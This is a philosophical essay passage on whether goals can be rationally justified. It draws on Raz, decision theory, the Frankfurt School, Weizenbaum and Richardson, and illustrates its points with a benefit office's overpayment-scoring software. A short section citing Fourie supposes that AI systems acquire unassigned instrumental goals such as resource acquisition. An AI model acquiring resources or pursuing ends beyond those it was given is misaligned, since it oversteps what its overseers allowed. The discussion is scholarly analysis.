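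Raz's own solution is that a person who neglects the means to their ends is malfunctioning. He imagines a woman who has resolved to buy a car, knows she cannot buy it without making an offer, and cheerfully says she never intends to make one. She is malfunctioning whether or not she should have the car. Raz calls this an "executive defect", a limit on her ability to act effectively. A murderer who dithers until the chemist's has closed has the same defect, even though the delay leaves everyone better off.

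Raz concludes that there is no separate instrumental kind of rationality. A teacher who believes he ought to care about his teaching, but doesn't, is weak-willed about his ends. One who cares but never gets round to commenting on his students' essays is weak-willed about the means. Raz judges both failures by the same standard. He accepts that adopting a goal can change what someone has reason to do, since a rare stamp matters more to a collector than to other people, but only if the goal was worth adopting. On this view, accurate software would be a bit like a decisive character, in that it helps the benefit office do what it has set out to do but gives it no reason to do it.

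On Raz's account, people whose plans don't fit together are functioning badly, but that does not obviously explain why they feel they have to change something when they notice. Sylvan writes in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* that later writers found that Raz's objections applied to demands for consistency in general, and that most now see no special problem with the instrumental demand. Sylvan disagrees and argues that philosophers can do without that demand.

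Some followers of Hume accept that the murderer has a reason. Schroeder (2007), in *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons*, imagines a Cousin Lucille who wants to be a successful axe-murderer. On his theory, she has a reason to stake out victims because it would help her, though the reason is extremely weak. He thinks this sounds false because people normally mention a reason only if it is worth considering. As an example, he tells readers that they have a reason to eat their cars. This sounds absurd, but a little less so once he explains that a car contains the recommended daily allowance of iron, and less still when he adds that this is about as poor as reasons get.

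For this to work, Schroeder has to reject what he calls proportionalism, the view that a reason has more weight when the desire behind it is stronger and when the action serves that desire better. Otherwise, if Lucille wanted to commit murder above everything else, she ought to do it. *In Defence of Proportionalism* (2014) replies that his arguments do not refute the view, but raises a different problem for it. The philosopher Alex Gregory objects that Schroeder's theory still produces far too many reasons.

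According to Schroeder, the strength of Lucille's desire does not decide how much her reason counts, so something else must, and a critic of her project would want to know what. Philosophers who give these replies disagree about whether a murderer has any reason to buy poison, but none of them thinks he ought to buy it just because he has decided to kill someone. Likewise, an agency cannot justify its software just by citing its own objective.

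### Consistent preferences can have opposite goals

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, gives a more exact account of rational choice but leaves what people should want just as open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the standard theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate. "Value" in this theory means value according to the person choosing.

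The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the central result. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, they wanted to describe exactly what people do when they try to obtain the most utility. HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* explains that they started from people's preferences between lotteries. A lottery here is any list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 50% chance of rain and a 50% chance of sun.

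The theorem applies to anyone whose preferences meet four conditions. They can compare any two lotteries. If they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C. If B falls between A and C, some mixture of A and C is as good to them as B. If they prefer A to B, mixing each with the same chance of a third lottery doesn't change that preference. A puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais challenges this last condition, called independence. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* nevertheless counts theorems of this type as the most compelling arguments for the principle that rational people maximise expected utility.

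If the four conditions hold, there is a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher probability-weighted average. The textbook *Game Theory (2013)* adds that this function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, which means that multiplying all the numbers by the same positive amount, or adding the same amount to each, does not change the preferences they describe. Only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

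Suppose two officials, Ann and Ben, are dealing with a claimant who is entitled to a payment. Ann wants the claimant to get the money, and Ben wants the claimant to go without.

| Outcome for the claimant | Ann's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Full payment | 1 | 0 |
| Half payment | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| No payment | 0 | 1 |

Suppose Ann assigns a utility of 1 to full payment, 0.6 to half payment and 0 to no payment, while Ben assigns 1, 0.4 and 0. Each can choose a certain half payment or a coin toss between full payment and none. The coin toss has an average utility of 0.5 for both, so Ann takes the half payment and Ben takes the coin toss. Multiplying Ann's numbers by 10 and adding 5 gives 15, 11 and 5, and she would still choose the half payment, because 11 is more than the coin toss's new average of 10. *Utility function*, a page on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point with flavours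 of ice cream.

Each of Ben's numbers is 1 minus Ann's, so he ranks every pair of lotteries in the opposite order. He also meets all four conditions. If Ann prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C, then Ben prefers C to B, B to A, and C to A, which is equally consistent, and the other conditions survive the reversal in the same way. This holds for any preferences whatever. For every consistent person with admirable goals there could be an equally consistent one with exactly the opposite goals, so consistency cannot be what makes a goal admirable. (The orthogonality thesis, the claim that a mind of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, goes further than this.)

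Consistency rules out some sets of preferences. If an agency preferred full payment to half, half to nothing, and nothing to full, its preferences would be cyclic, and critics could object to them without taking a view on welfare. But the agency could break the cycle by reversing any one of the three preferences, and the theorem does not determine which.

### Artefacts get their ends from outside

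Ann and Ben have goals of their own, at least in the sense that they can care about them. A machine's ends come from the people who make and use it. In *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, Fourie (2025) explains this with Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts. An oak grows and reproduces because of what it is. A bed burns because it is wood, but it is for sleeping on because someone made it for that. Fourie treats advanced AI systems as very complicated artefacts whose designers, trainers and users impose ends on them, although he allows that a lot may go on inside them within those limits.

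Once someone imposes an end, some things become necessary for achieving it. Aristotle called this hypothetical necessity. A bed, for example, has to be stable, roughly level and about the right height. Fourie uses the idea to explain why AI systems may pursue goals that nobody gave them. If developers reward a system for planning far ahead and then use it where resources are scarce, acquiring resources can become necessary for its task. He concludes that people should expect such instrumental goals and manage them, since they are not faults that better engineering will remove.

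Hypothetical necessity is the necessity of a means given an end, so it cannot supply a reason for the end. A poisoner's need for certain drugs to kill someone is as real as a doctor's need for certain drugs to cure someone. An office that wants to find claimants who will abandon a rightful claim may need records of who has given up in the past, but that need justifies collecting the records only if the search itself is justified.

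Fourie notes that people can give the same system different ends at different levels, and that these ends may conflict. The French family-benefit score, for example, predicts long overpayments, while the fund's stated aim is correct payment. Part of the case for the score's objective is therefore that it is a means to correct payment. Evidence can test that claim, but the fund's aim needs a different kind of defence.

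People also often get their ends from outside. A manager may tell a clerk to hunt for overpayments, which the clerk may never have thought about before, but the clerk can object or resign. On the wide-scope reading, someone with a bad end can always put things right by dropping it. The scoring software that benefit offices use cannot drop its end, so the people in charge have to do it.

### If all reasons rest on desires

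If machines get their ends from people, it matters a great deal whether those people's ends can be justified by anything beyond the fact that people want them. Humeans say they can't, and they have a good case. Schroeder starts from two people invited to a party with dancing. Ronnie loves to dance and Bradley can't stand it, so the dancing gives Ronnie a reason to go and Bradley a reason to stay away. Their desires explain the difference completely. It is simpler to suppose that all reasons work like this than to add a second kind that applies to people whatever they care about and needs a different explanation.

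In another argument, reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Dreier says that nobody can give a reason to a person who refuses to move from ends to means, just as nobody can prove anything to a person who accepts every premise and refuses to draw the conclusion. He infers that the only ultimate reasons are instrumental ones. His premise is plausible, but the inference is weak. Even if people need a certain ability to respond to reasons, we can't infer from this which reasons there are.

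A Humean can still criticize an agency's objective if it rests on a factual mistake or defeats something the agency wants more. The Humean view also does not assume that people are selfish. Hume counted benevolence and kindness to children among the calm passions, which people mistake for reason because they cause so little disturbance. On this account, an official who calmly concludes that the state should relieve hardship may be reporting a desire, possibly one that most people share.

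If reasons depend on desires, it is hard to explain why people who lack the relevant desire have a reason to act morally. If torturing children is wrong, there ought to be a reason against it even for someone who cares nothing about morality or other people's pain. Some philosophers have accepted that there may be no such reason. Schroeder reads J. L. Mackie as concluding that moral claims are false, Gilbert Harman that they hold only relative to particular people, and Philippa Foot that morality can apply to someone who has no reason to obey it. Schroeder himself hopes to show that behaving morally would serve almost any desire at least slightly, so that everyone has a reason to do it. He admits that this still needs a good deal of defence. Because he rejects proportionalism, he can say that such a reason is weighty even though moral behaviour serves the desire only slightly. Evers, in *Humean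 agent-neutral reasons?*, argues that the attempt to make such reasons weighty whatever people desire fails.

If the Humeans are right, an objective can be justified only to those whose desires it serves. Software that deters people from claiming money they are entitled to might be justified to a finance minister who wants to cut spending, but not to the people who lose the money. Their desires give them a reason to fight it, and neither side need be mistaken.

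Reaching a single verdict requires deciding whose desires to count: the minister's, the claimants', or everyone's. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not provide a way to add up different people's desires. Each person's utilities have their own arbitrary zero and unit, so Ann's 0.6 cannot be compared with Ben's 0.4. To add them, someone has to choose a common scale and decide how much weight each person gets. If all reasons rest on desires, a minister has no reason to count everyone equally unless the minister wants to or would gain by pretending to want to.

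## Weber, the Frankfurt School and the critique of instrumental reason

A minister who cuts spending by using software to deter people from claiming benefits may be making no mistake that Hume would recognise. In the twentieth century, several German thinkers believed that whole societies had begun to reason as this minister does. The sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) described the change. Max Horkheimer, Theodor Adorno and Herbert Marcuse, members of the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt, thought it had been a disaster. Jürgen Habermas, a generation younger, tried to work out exactly what had gone wrong.

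Their complaint, usually called the critique of instrumental reason, contains several claims, and a reader can accept some of them without the others:

- Working out the best means to an end does not show that the end is worth pursuing.
- Modern people have come to treat this kind of working-out as the whole of reason, so they no longer judge ends.
- People who learn to treat nature as material for use end up treating one another, and themselves, in the same way.
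- Technology is not neutral between purposes, because its designers build some purposes into it.
- Officials and markets now settle by calculation many questions that people should settle by argument.

Hume would have agreed that finding good means to an end does not justify the end. The other claims are about history and society and need their own evidence.

### Weber on efficiency and ultimate values

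In *Economy and Society*, Weber sorted actions by what people have in mind when they act, and counted two types as rational. An action is instrumentally rational if someone chooses it after working out how things and other people will behave and what the action will achieve. It is value-rational if someone does it because they believe in its value for its own sake, on ethical, religious or artistic grounds, whatever its chances of success. A benefit officer who tells claimants the truth because honest offices get fewer appeals is being instrumentally rational, while one who would do so even if it doubled the number of appeals is being value-rational.

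Instrumentally rational and value-rational action both involve thought. In Weber's account, an instrumentally rational person weighs ends against one another and considers side effects, while a value-rational person has to work out what their convictions require. But Weber observed that acting on a value looks irrational from the standpoint of efficiency, because the more absolute the value, the less attention the person pays to consequences.

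In *Science as a Vocation*, a lecture he gave in Munich in 1917, Weber asked what scientists can tell people about how to live. He thought they could say which means would work, what the side effects would be, and which ultimate values a policy depends on, but could not choose between those values, which he compared to warring gods. Medicine was one of his examples. Doctors know how to keep people alive, but medical science is based on the unexamined assumption that life is worth preserving.

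An adviser who kept to Weber's limits could still be useful to a benefit office. She could point out that its aim of recovering every overpayment conflicts with its aim of never pushing a family into debt, and that it will have to give up part of one, but she could not tell it which. Weber had a good argument that facts alone do not settle values. But people may still be able to reason about ultimate values, unless science is the only kind of reasoning.

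### Horkheimer on subjective and objective reason

Horkheimer (1947), in *Eclipse of Reason*, begins with the ordinary man, who will say, if pressed, that reasonable things are useful. Horkheimer calls this subjective reason, the ability to calculate probabilities and so fit the right means to a given end. People who reason only this way take their ends for granted, or assume that the ends serve the survival of a person or a community. They can compare two aims only if both serve a third. For example, a benefit office reasoning this way could compare looking for overpayments with looking for underpayments as ways of paying people correctly, but it could not judge whether correct payment matters.

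Objective reason is his term for the older view of Plato, Aristotle, the medieval scholastics and the German idealists. They held that the world has a rational order, which includes human beings and their aims, and that a life is reasonable to the extent that it fits this order. They treated calculation as only a limited part of reason. In the *Republic*, Plato tried to prove that someone who lived by the objective order would also be happy.

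Horkheimer argues that philosophers first used reason to get rid of superstition, then came to regard every claim about objective value as another superstition. People still pursue justice, equality, happiness and tolerance, but they can no longer say why these are better than their opposites. He saw a political danger in this. The Nazis had closed his institute in 1933 and driven him into exile. In the period of free markets, he writes, many people accepted human rights as a good instrument for controlling governments and keeping the peace. If powerful economic groups came to find dictatorship more useful, nobody could raise an objection "founded on reason", except that it might endanger those groups' own interests.

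Horkheimer partly blames Weber for philosophy's retreat from defining human goals, and calls Weber's pessimism about rational insight a stepping-stone in that retreat. He also discusses Bertrand Russell, who thought that ultimate ethical values were subjective but wrote "What is horrible I will see as horrible." Horkheimer admired this inconsistency, and thought that Russell, to be consistent, would have to admit that no action is horrible. A follower of Hume need not accept this. Russell could call torture horrible because of how he and almost everyone else feel about it, and campaign against it on that basis. But he could not show that a torturer who felt differently had made a mistake.

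### From mastering nature to mastering people

Adorno and Horkheimer also argue in *Dialectic of Enlightenment* that "myth is already enlightenment, and enlightenment reverts to mythology." In their account, the old myths were already attempts to explain nature and so control it. Modern science offers far more control, but scientists get it by describing the world in terms they can calculate and leaving out whatever does not fit. People then rebuild the world to match the description, eventually forget that they made it, and treat existing facts as beyond change, as their ancestors treated fate.

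The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Horkheimer* explains how the domination of nature is supposed to extend to people in Horkheimer and Adorno's *Dialectic of Enlightenment*. To exploit nature efficiently, people must also discipline their own desires, until they value even health and happiness for what these enable them to do. The book's model of such a person is Homer's Odysseus, who escapes the Cyclops by saying that his name is "Nobody". In Horkheimer and Adorno's reading, he survives by turning himself into an instrument, and so gives up much of his self. Another chapter links Kant, who wanted the will to follow reason and not inclination, with the Marquis de Sade. Sade's characters arrange their orgies so rigorously that the arrangement matters more than the pleasure, and they subjugate other people to it.

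*Dialectic of Enlightenment* links the domination of nature to the domination of people, but its readings of Homer and Sade are not evidence about how societies changed, and people can farm land without dominating one another. A more modest claim is easier to believe, that officials who see claimants mainly as probabilities of overpayment may start to treat them with less consideration. Researchers could test this by comparing how caseworkers behave when they can and cannot see a claimant's score, but the book does not.

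The best-known objection to the book, made by Habermas, is that it undermines itself. Horkheimer and Adorno use reason to argue that reason is a tool of domination. If they are right, it is hard to see why anyone should trust their argument, or how they could show that domination is bad. The Institute for Social Ecology's *Redeeming Reason* (1998) defends them by quoting their stated aim of preparing "a positive conception of enlightenment" and Adorno's view that people should neither treat rationality as absolute nor reject it altogether. On this reading, modern societies are not rational enough, because they have highly developed means but have lost sight of the goal, a rational human order.

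The objection succeeds if Horkheimer and Adorno mean that all reasoning is domination, because their own argument would then be domination too. If they mean only that the kind of reasoning now in favour serves domination, they can avoid the contradiction by using another kind, but they would have to say what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds only hints in their writings of the 1940s, such as thinking that does not let its concepts become fixed, art like Picasso's *Guernica*, and the solidarity of people who have suffered together. These would not much help a committee decide what a benefit office should look for.

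### Marcuse on purposes inside technology

In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) and an essay on Weber from the same period, Marcuse argued that an interest in controlling people shapes the design of a technology and is not something its owners add afterwards. He therefore rejected the view that technology is neutral, with engineers supplying the means and other people choosing the ends. On his account, an assembly line is more than an efficient way of making cars, because its designers built in control over workers when they let the machine set the pace. Marcuse hoped that a freer society would develop a different kind of science and technology, which would no longer treat nature as mere raw material.

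Feenberg, in *The Rational Critique of Rationality*, defends a more precise version of this idea. He distinguishes prejudice against particular people from "formal bias", in which rational rules or designs favour one group even though the people who apply them are not prejudiced. His model is Marx's account of wages, in which employers pay the full market value of labour, which is what it costs to keep a worker alive and working. But the employer decides how long the working day lasts, so workers produce more than their wages are worth without being cheated. Feenberg also mentions redlining, where lenders or insurers turn away whole districts by applying a general rule. He argues that engineering considerations usually leave several workable designs, and that those with power decide which one gets built.

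This version can be checked case by case, by looking for a workable design that would have favoured someone else. For example, the French family-benefit score would have served different people if its model had looked for underpayments. Engineers could build that model with the same statistical methods, so a particular tool can have a purpose built into it while the technique behind it remains available for the opposite purpose. Such examples support Feenberg, but not Marcuse's larger claim that technical reason itself is a form of domination.

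### Habermas on calculation and argument

Habermas replied to Marcuse in *Technology and Science as "Ideology"* (1968). He doubted that a fundamentally different technology was possible, because people will always have to work to meet their needs, and work requires finding effective ways to do things. He called this kind of thinking purposive reason and saw nothing wrong with using it for work. But people also need to reach an understanding with one another about how to live together, and they cannot do this by calculating how to get their way.

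In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), Habermas argues that someone who speaks seriously to another person implies that what they say is true, that they have the right to say it, and that they mean it. The listener can question any of these, and the speaker then owes them reasons. Suppose an official tells a claimant to hand over her bank statements. She can ask whether the office needs them, whether it has a right to them, and whether the official is being honest about why he wants them. Threatening her might get him the statements sooner, but it would not answer her questions.

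Habermas argued that people can support claims about what is right with reasons, much as they support claims of fact. In his view, a rule is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a discussion decided only by the better argument, which is a more demanding standard than winning a vote. He thought modern societies had gone wrong by letting money and administrative power take over areas such as family life, education and public debate, where people need to reach an understanding. He called this the colonisation of the lifeworld.

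Habermas can criticise calculation without undermining himself because he uses argument to show that it has spread too far. But Feenberg thinks Habermas conceded too much. He writes that Habermas and his followers seem to believe experts can settle technical questions properly as long as they do not overstep their authority, and that they dropped the critique of technology just as technology was becoming a major political issue.

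The benefit office shows why the boundary is hard to draw. Even if the public discusses whether to hunt for overpayments and engineers then build the software, the software contains a number for how bad a missed overpayment is compared with a needless investigation. Habermas could reply that he is dividing questions, not professions, so this number is a matter for public argument too. That reply is good in principle, but in practice someone has to notice that the number expresses a value judgement, and people who have left the design to the experts are not well placed to notice.

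### Weizenbaum on deciding and choosing

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, brought the critique to computing. He was born in Berlin in 1923 and fled Nazi Germany with his parents at the age of 13. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' words into questions. He was startled that users quickly became emotionally involved with it, and that some readers of his work saw it as the beginning of automated therapy.

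Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) has a chapter against "the imperialism of instrumental reason". *Judging Computation* lists Horkheimer and the political philosopher Hannah Arendt among the writers he drew on. *The Limits of Computation*, which rereads the book in the light of ChatGPT, quotes a passage he took from Arendt about American policy-makers who "did not judge; they calculated". The University of St Andrews' notes on the book summarise one of his examples: some scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam but did not think a moral objection was enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines as an alternative.

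Weizenbaum distinguished deciding from choosing. As Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* explains, he saw deciding as computation, which people can program, and choosing as the product of judgement, which also involves factors such as emotion. Software can decide which claims to flag, for example, but only after someone has chosen what is worth finding. He concluded that people should never let computers make important decisions, because computers lack compassion and wisdom.

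He stated this conclusion in a weaker and a stronger form. Angus (1979), in *Wisdom and Machines*, quotes him as saying that people should not "now" give computers tasks that demand wisdom, since nobody yet knows how to make computers wise. This objection would no longer hold if somebody found out how. But he also wrote that computers might reach correct decisions in law or psychiatry, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

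Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, argues against the stronger statement. Weizenbaum had compared computers to outsiders in a foreign culture, and Moor answers that a well-informed outsider can be perfectly competent. A visiting doctor, for example, may treat people better than anyone local could. If a computer gave outstanding justifications for its legal decisions, from detailed precedents to a theory of justice, people would have grounds for trusting it. The competence of computers is an empirical question, and Moor's approach of testing it has aged better than setting any fixed limit.

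Moor thinks computers should never decide "what our basic goals and values" should be, because people want computers to work for human ends and because, by definition, there are no further values by which to judge the basic ones. This brings him close to Weber, since he can test whether a computer serves the goals people already have but has no way to test the goals themselves.

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", was less patient with Weizenbaum's book. McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, would blame the assumptions, not rationality, if the Defense Department put wrong assumptions into a program and got wrong answers. This fairly answers the claim that calculation is corrupting in itself. But a bad goal can be one of the wrong assumptions, and more careful calculation will not reveal it.

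Weizenbaum's quarrel with McCarthy also shows that much of his book is not about whether a system's objectives can be justified. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) accepts McCarthy's remark that computers should not do a task that nobody should do. They disagreed about whether computers should do psychotherapy, which both thought worthwhile. Weizenbaum feared that patients who confided in a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects. That is a reason to keep machines out of worthwhile work, but it does not help anyone judge which work is worthwhile. For example, denying people benefits they are entitled to would be no better if kind clerks did it by hand.

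### Morozov on computing without fixed goals

In an essay for Boston Review (2024), Evgeny Morozov applies the critique to the history of artificial intelligence. He argues that the field's founders took intelligence to mean reaching goals. In 1957 Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw built the General Problem Solver, a program that searched for means to a given end and worked best when the goal was clear and the rules never changed. Morozov thinks this resembles office work because the companies, government agencies and armed forces that backed the research, which he calls the "Efficiency Lobby", wanted machines to do what their clerks did.

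Simon tried to build a science of public administration before he turned to artificial intelligence. *Making Choices Rational* argues that the models of decision-making in both fields both describe and shape how organisations decide. Weizenbaum (1975) attacked Simon for suggesting that a man, like an ant, is "quite simple", and that his behaviour looks complex mostly because his surroundings are complex.

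As an alternative, Morozov's essay in Boston Review revives an idea of Hans Otto Storm, a radio engineer and novelist who died in 1941. Storm contrasted design, in which a maker starts with a goal and looks for suitable materials, with what he called eolithism, in which the maker starts with a stone and discovers what it is good for. He took the name from eoliths, stones that Stone Age people supposedly picked up and used more or less as they found them. Morozov also borrows the philosopher Martin Heidegger's idea that people bored with hammering may stop and wonder what the hammering is for.

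People often find their goals in this way, and an office that fixes its objective before it has met any claimants may miss better objectives. But finding a goal is different from judging it. Someone who picks up a stone may discover that it can crack nuts or injure people. In Morozov's history, too, a tool's origins need not determine its use. His examples include the Coordinator, a 1980s program that labelled messages at work as requests, promises or orders. Critics said it strengthened managers, and Morozov agrees that it often did, but he adds that social movements could have used it just as well.

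### Did people once judge ends better?

Horkheimer claims that people used to judge ends by reason and have largely stopped. His evidence comes mostly from the history of philosophy, and he weakens his case by conceding that both kinds of reason existed from the beginning and that reason "has never really directed social reality". So at most, philosophers lost confidence that they could judge ends. Even that confidence was never universal, since the character Thrasymachus in Plato's *Republic* argues that justice is only the advantage of the stronger.

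The older philosophers did not always judge ends well. Aristotle thought that some people were slaves by nature. Campaigners abolished slavery across much of the world during the centuries when, according to Horkheimer, objective reason was fading. They did so partly by arguing that there are things nobody should do to another human being.

There is better evidence for a narrower claim, that people calculate more than they used to. Feenberg notes that people in every society have tried to be efficient, but only in modern societies is measuring and improving efficiency the main work of large organisations. People may still argue about ends as much as ever. To show that such argument had declined, a historian would have to compare how often, and how well, officials and citizens examined their aims in different periods. The French ethics committee's question about underpayments is a recent example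 of people examining an aim.

### Looking for a method

Even a proven decline would show only that people had stopped judging ends, perhaps for good reason, as when they largely stopped consulting horoscopes about affairs of state. Horkheimer's main argument is that if reason cannot judge ends, there is no reasoned objection to dictatorship. This alarming conclusion does not make the premise false. His supporters could reasonably reply that some objections to dictatorship are so obviously good that any theory which rules them out must be mistaken. A follower of Hume would answer that these objections seem obvious because people feel strongly about dictatorship.

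He also argued, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that people who care only about preserving themselves lose any idea of what makes the self worth preserving. This shows that someone who values only survival needs some other end, but not which one.

Horkheimer could not simply go back to Plato, because in the 1930s he had rejected grand metaphysical systems on the ground that human knowledge is finite. He never put a procedure for judging ends in their place. *A Critique of Instrumental Reason in Economics* (1995) describes objective reason more modestly, as reflecting on one's goals and trying to work out what preferences one ought to hold. This does not require belief in a rational universe, but the description does not explain how to do it. Angus makes the same complaint about Weizenbaum, whose readers learn that judgement is more than calculation but not what judgement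 is. Angus warns that without some account of judgement, readers may recoil from "an empty faith in an undefined other" and go back to technique.

Horkheimer came closest to a method for judging objectives by starting from what is bad. He wrote in 1933 that the human striving for happiness, by which he meant mainly freedom from suffering, needs no justification. In notes from the late 1960s, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he denied that anyone could form a positive conception of the good but allowed that one could define it as "the attempt to abolish evil". That is enough to condemn some objectives without a theory of the good life, such as sending poor families an extra form in the hope that they will give up.

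The aim of reducing suffering is less help in choosing whether to look for overpayments or underpayments, since either search could relieve some hardship and cause some. Officials would have to compare different kinds of suffering and decide whose comes first. Habermas at least offers them a procedure, in which everyone affected discusses the question and sees which reasons withstand criticism. His critics can still ask whether such an agreement would show that one end is better than another, or only that the participants had come to want the same thing.

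## Whether goals can be reasoned about

Two officials might agree on every fact about a benefit office and still disagree about its goal, one wanting it to look for overpayments and the other for underpayments. The economist Lionel Robbins wrote that "there is no room for argument" where values are in question. Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, attacks this view, which he says once dominated economics. Philosophers call the general doctrine instrumentalism. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, defines it as the claim that people can be more or less rational in choosing means to their ends, but not in having the ends.

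If instrumentalism is true, the two officials can only bargain, vote or use their rank, and whether an objective is justified depends only on who prevails. The case against instrumentalism starts from a remark that seems to support it.

### Aristotle on what contributes to an end

Aristotle writes in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that "we deliberate not about ends but about means." A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, or a statesman about whether to produce law and order. They assume the end and consider how to reach it.

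"Means" loosely translates Aristotle's Greek phrase for whatever is "toward" an end. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, points out that something can be toward an end by causing it, as a cloak causes warmth, or by being part of it, as friendship is part of a happy life. People who decide that a happy life includes friendship have worked out some of what happiness is. On Wiggins's reading, Aristotle counted this as deliberation too, and thought that discovering and specifying the end was partly an intellectual problem.

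Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, argues that Aristotle meant it literally when he wrote that we do not deliberate about ends. She objects that if deciding what counts as the end is deliberation about what is toward the end, the distinction between the two disappears, yet Aristotle drew it repeatedly. In her account, he used "deliberation" narrowly, for practical matters within our power. That excludes geometry, the solstices and how to spell a word, and it also excludes our ultimate ends, because nature sets those. She concludes that he placed ends beyond individual deliberation but not beyond reason, since he thought that people could search for, define and examine their ends.

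Both readings therefore count against instrumentalism. Cammack's also applies to the objectives of public bodies. Human beings may seek happiness by nature, but people decided that a benefit office should look for overpayments. A minister can change that objective by letter, so by Aristotle's own test it is a proper subject for deliberation.

### Kolnai on choosing between means

The philosopher Aurel Kolnai reversed Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about means, not ends, in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1961–2). Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons*, credits him with the point that discovering a causal means to an end is not in itself practical reasoning.

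Suppose an official can recover an overpayment from a family by withholding all of next month's benefit, deducting £20 a month, or going to court. If all three would work and she cared only about getting the money back, she would have little to deliberate about. But the methods have different effects on the family's rent, the office's reputation and her colleagues' time, so to choose one she must also decide how much each of these matters, which is a question about ends.

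Williams adds kinds of deliberation other than finding means. People work out how to fit two aims together by pursuing one before the other. If they want to be entertained, they decide what would make an entertaining evening. They imagine in detail what it would be like to get what they want, and sometimes stop wanting it. Garver, in a review of Henry Richardson's *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, gives the example of someone who sets out to become a doctor but finds law school more appealing the more he sees of medicine.

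An instrumentalist can accept all of this. People change their ends while thinking, but they also change them when they fall in love or get drunk, and nobody calls that reasoning. Richardson (1994) admits in *Specifying ends*, a chapter of the book Garver reviews, that showing people deliberate about ends may look like "a purely verbal victory". He still has to show that people can deliberate about ends well or badly.

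### Richardson's method

Richardson argues that people can reason about a vague end by making it more definite. Millgram's *Specificationism* (2008) illustrates the need for this with Aramis, a French transport project of the 1970s and 1980s. Aramis was to carry passengers to their destinations without changes or intermediate stops, and public bodies and their main contractor spent about half a billion francs on it. Many commuters would want such a system, but the goal is too vague to tell an engineer what to build or which parts to order.

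The method has three steps. First, someone states the end. Richardson thinks that most ends are not absolute rules covering every case, so people can qualify an end without abandoning it. Second, they make the end more definite, usually by adding who, what, when or how. Roughly, anything that achieves the more definite end must also achieve the original one, or they have replaced the original end with a different one. Third, they test the result against everything else they are trying to do. *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, Richardson's 1986 dissertation, describes this step as finding the specification that gives "the best fit among all of one's ends".

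A specification fits well when the ends don't contradict each other and one helps to explain why another is worth having. If it fits badly, people can change the specification, the original end, or one of the ends they tested it against. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* describes this as pruning and adjusting, and traces the idea to the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought people should revise principles in the light of particular judgements as well as the other way round.

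The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued that when two considerations conflict, only a third that is more general and more certain can decide between them, so rational people need one supreme principle. Richardson replies that the more general consideration is often the less certain one. Most people are surer that it would be wrong to leave a particular family without food than they are of any general theory of welfare. They can reasonably revise the theory to fit that judgement, even if they have no common scale on which to weigh the two.

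### Specifying a welfare office's end

*Ends in deliberation* (1994), another chapter of Richardson's book, describes some ends as more final than others because people let them regulate or override the rest. For example, a welfare office's stated end might be to "reduce overpayment", regulated by its wider end of supporting people in need.

Of the office's 10,000 claims, 200 are overpaid. Say that 80 of these are overpaid by £2,000 on average and 120 by £100, making £172,000 in all, and that pursuing each debt costs the office £150. Officials could make the stated end more definite in several ways:

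| What "reduce overpayment" might mean | How the office could achieve it | Fit with supporting people in need |
|---|---|---|
| Pay out less money in error | Refuse any claim with a doubtful detail | Poor, because many people who qualify would get nothing |
| Recover every overpayment in full | Pursue all 200 debts and withhold benefit until each household has repaid | Mixed, because some households would go short |
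| Stop large overpayments early and recover them gradually | Check the 80 large cases first and cap the monthly repayments | Better, because it recovers most of the money and does less harm |

To recover every overpayment, the office would spend £18,000 pursuing the 120 small debts and collect at most £12,000 from them, leaving at least £6,000 less for everyone else. Pursuing the large debts, which bring in 93% of the money, would cost £12,000.

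The scheme to send claimants an extra form so that they give up fails at the second step, before the question of fit arises. Those claimants are owed their money, so driving them away saves money but does not reduce overpayment. An official who proposed the scheme as a way to reduce overpayment would have changed the goal to saving money while still calling it reducing overpayment.

As the officials test the remaining options, they also reconsider the wider goal. An overpaid family may be poor even with the extra money, in which case the mistake has helped people in need. If need were all that mattered, the office should perhaps let the family keep the money. But another family with the same income received only the correct amount, and the officials may think they should treat the two alike. They now have a reason to recover money even from poor households, and a reason to do it slowly. They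 might settle on the goal of finding large, lasting overpayments early and recovering them at a rate that leaves each household enough to live on.

Reducing overpayment is a means of supporting people in need, not part of that support, and it serves that purpose only if the recovered money goes to other claimants. If the finance ministry spends the money on roads, the office needs another reason to search for overpayments, such as fairness to taxpayers.

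Some of these answers are clearly better than others, and an official could explain why to a colleague who disagreed at first. The answers can't be deduced from the words "reduce overpayment", and reaching them involves little searching for efficient means. This is good evidence that people can reason about an assigned objective, at least when it serves a wider purpose.

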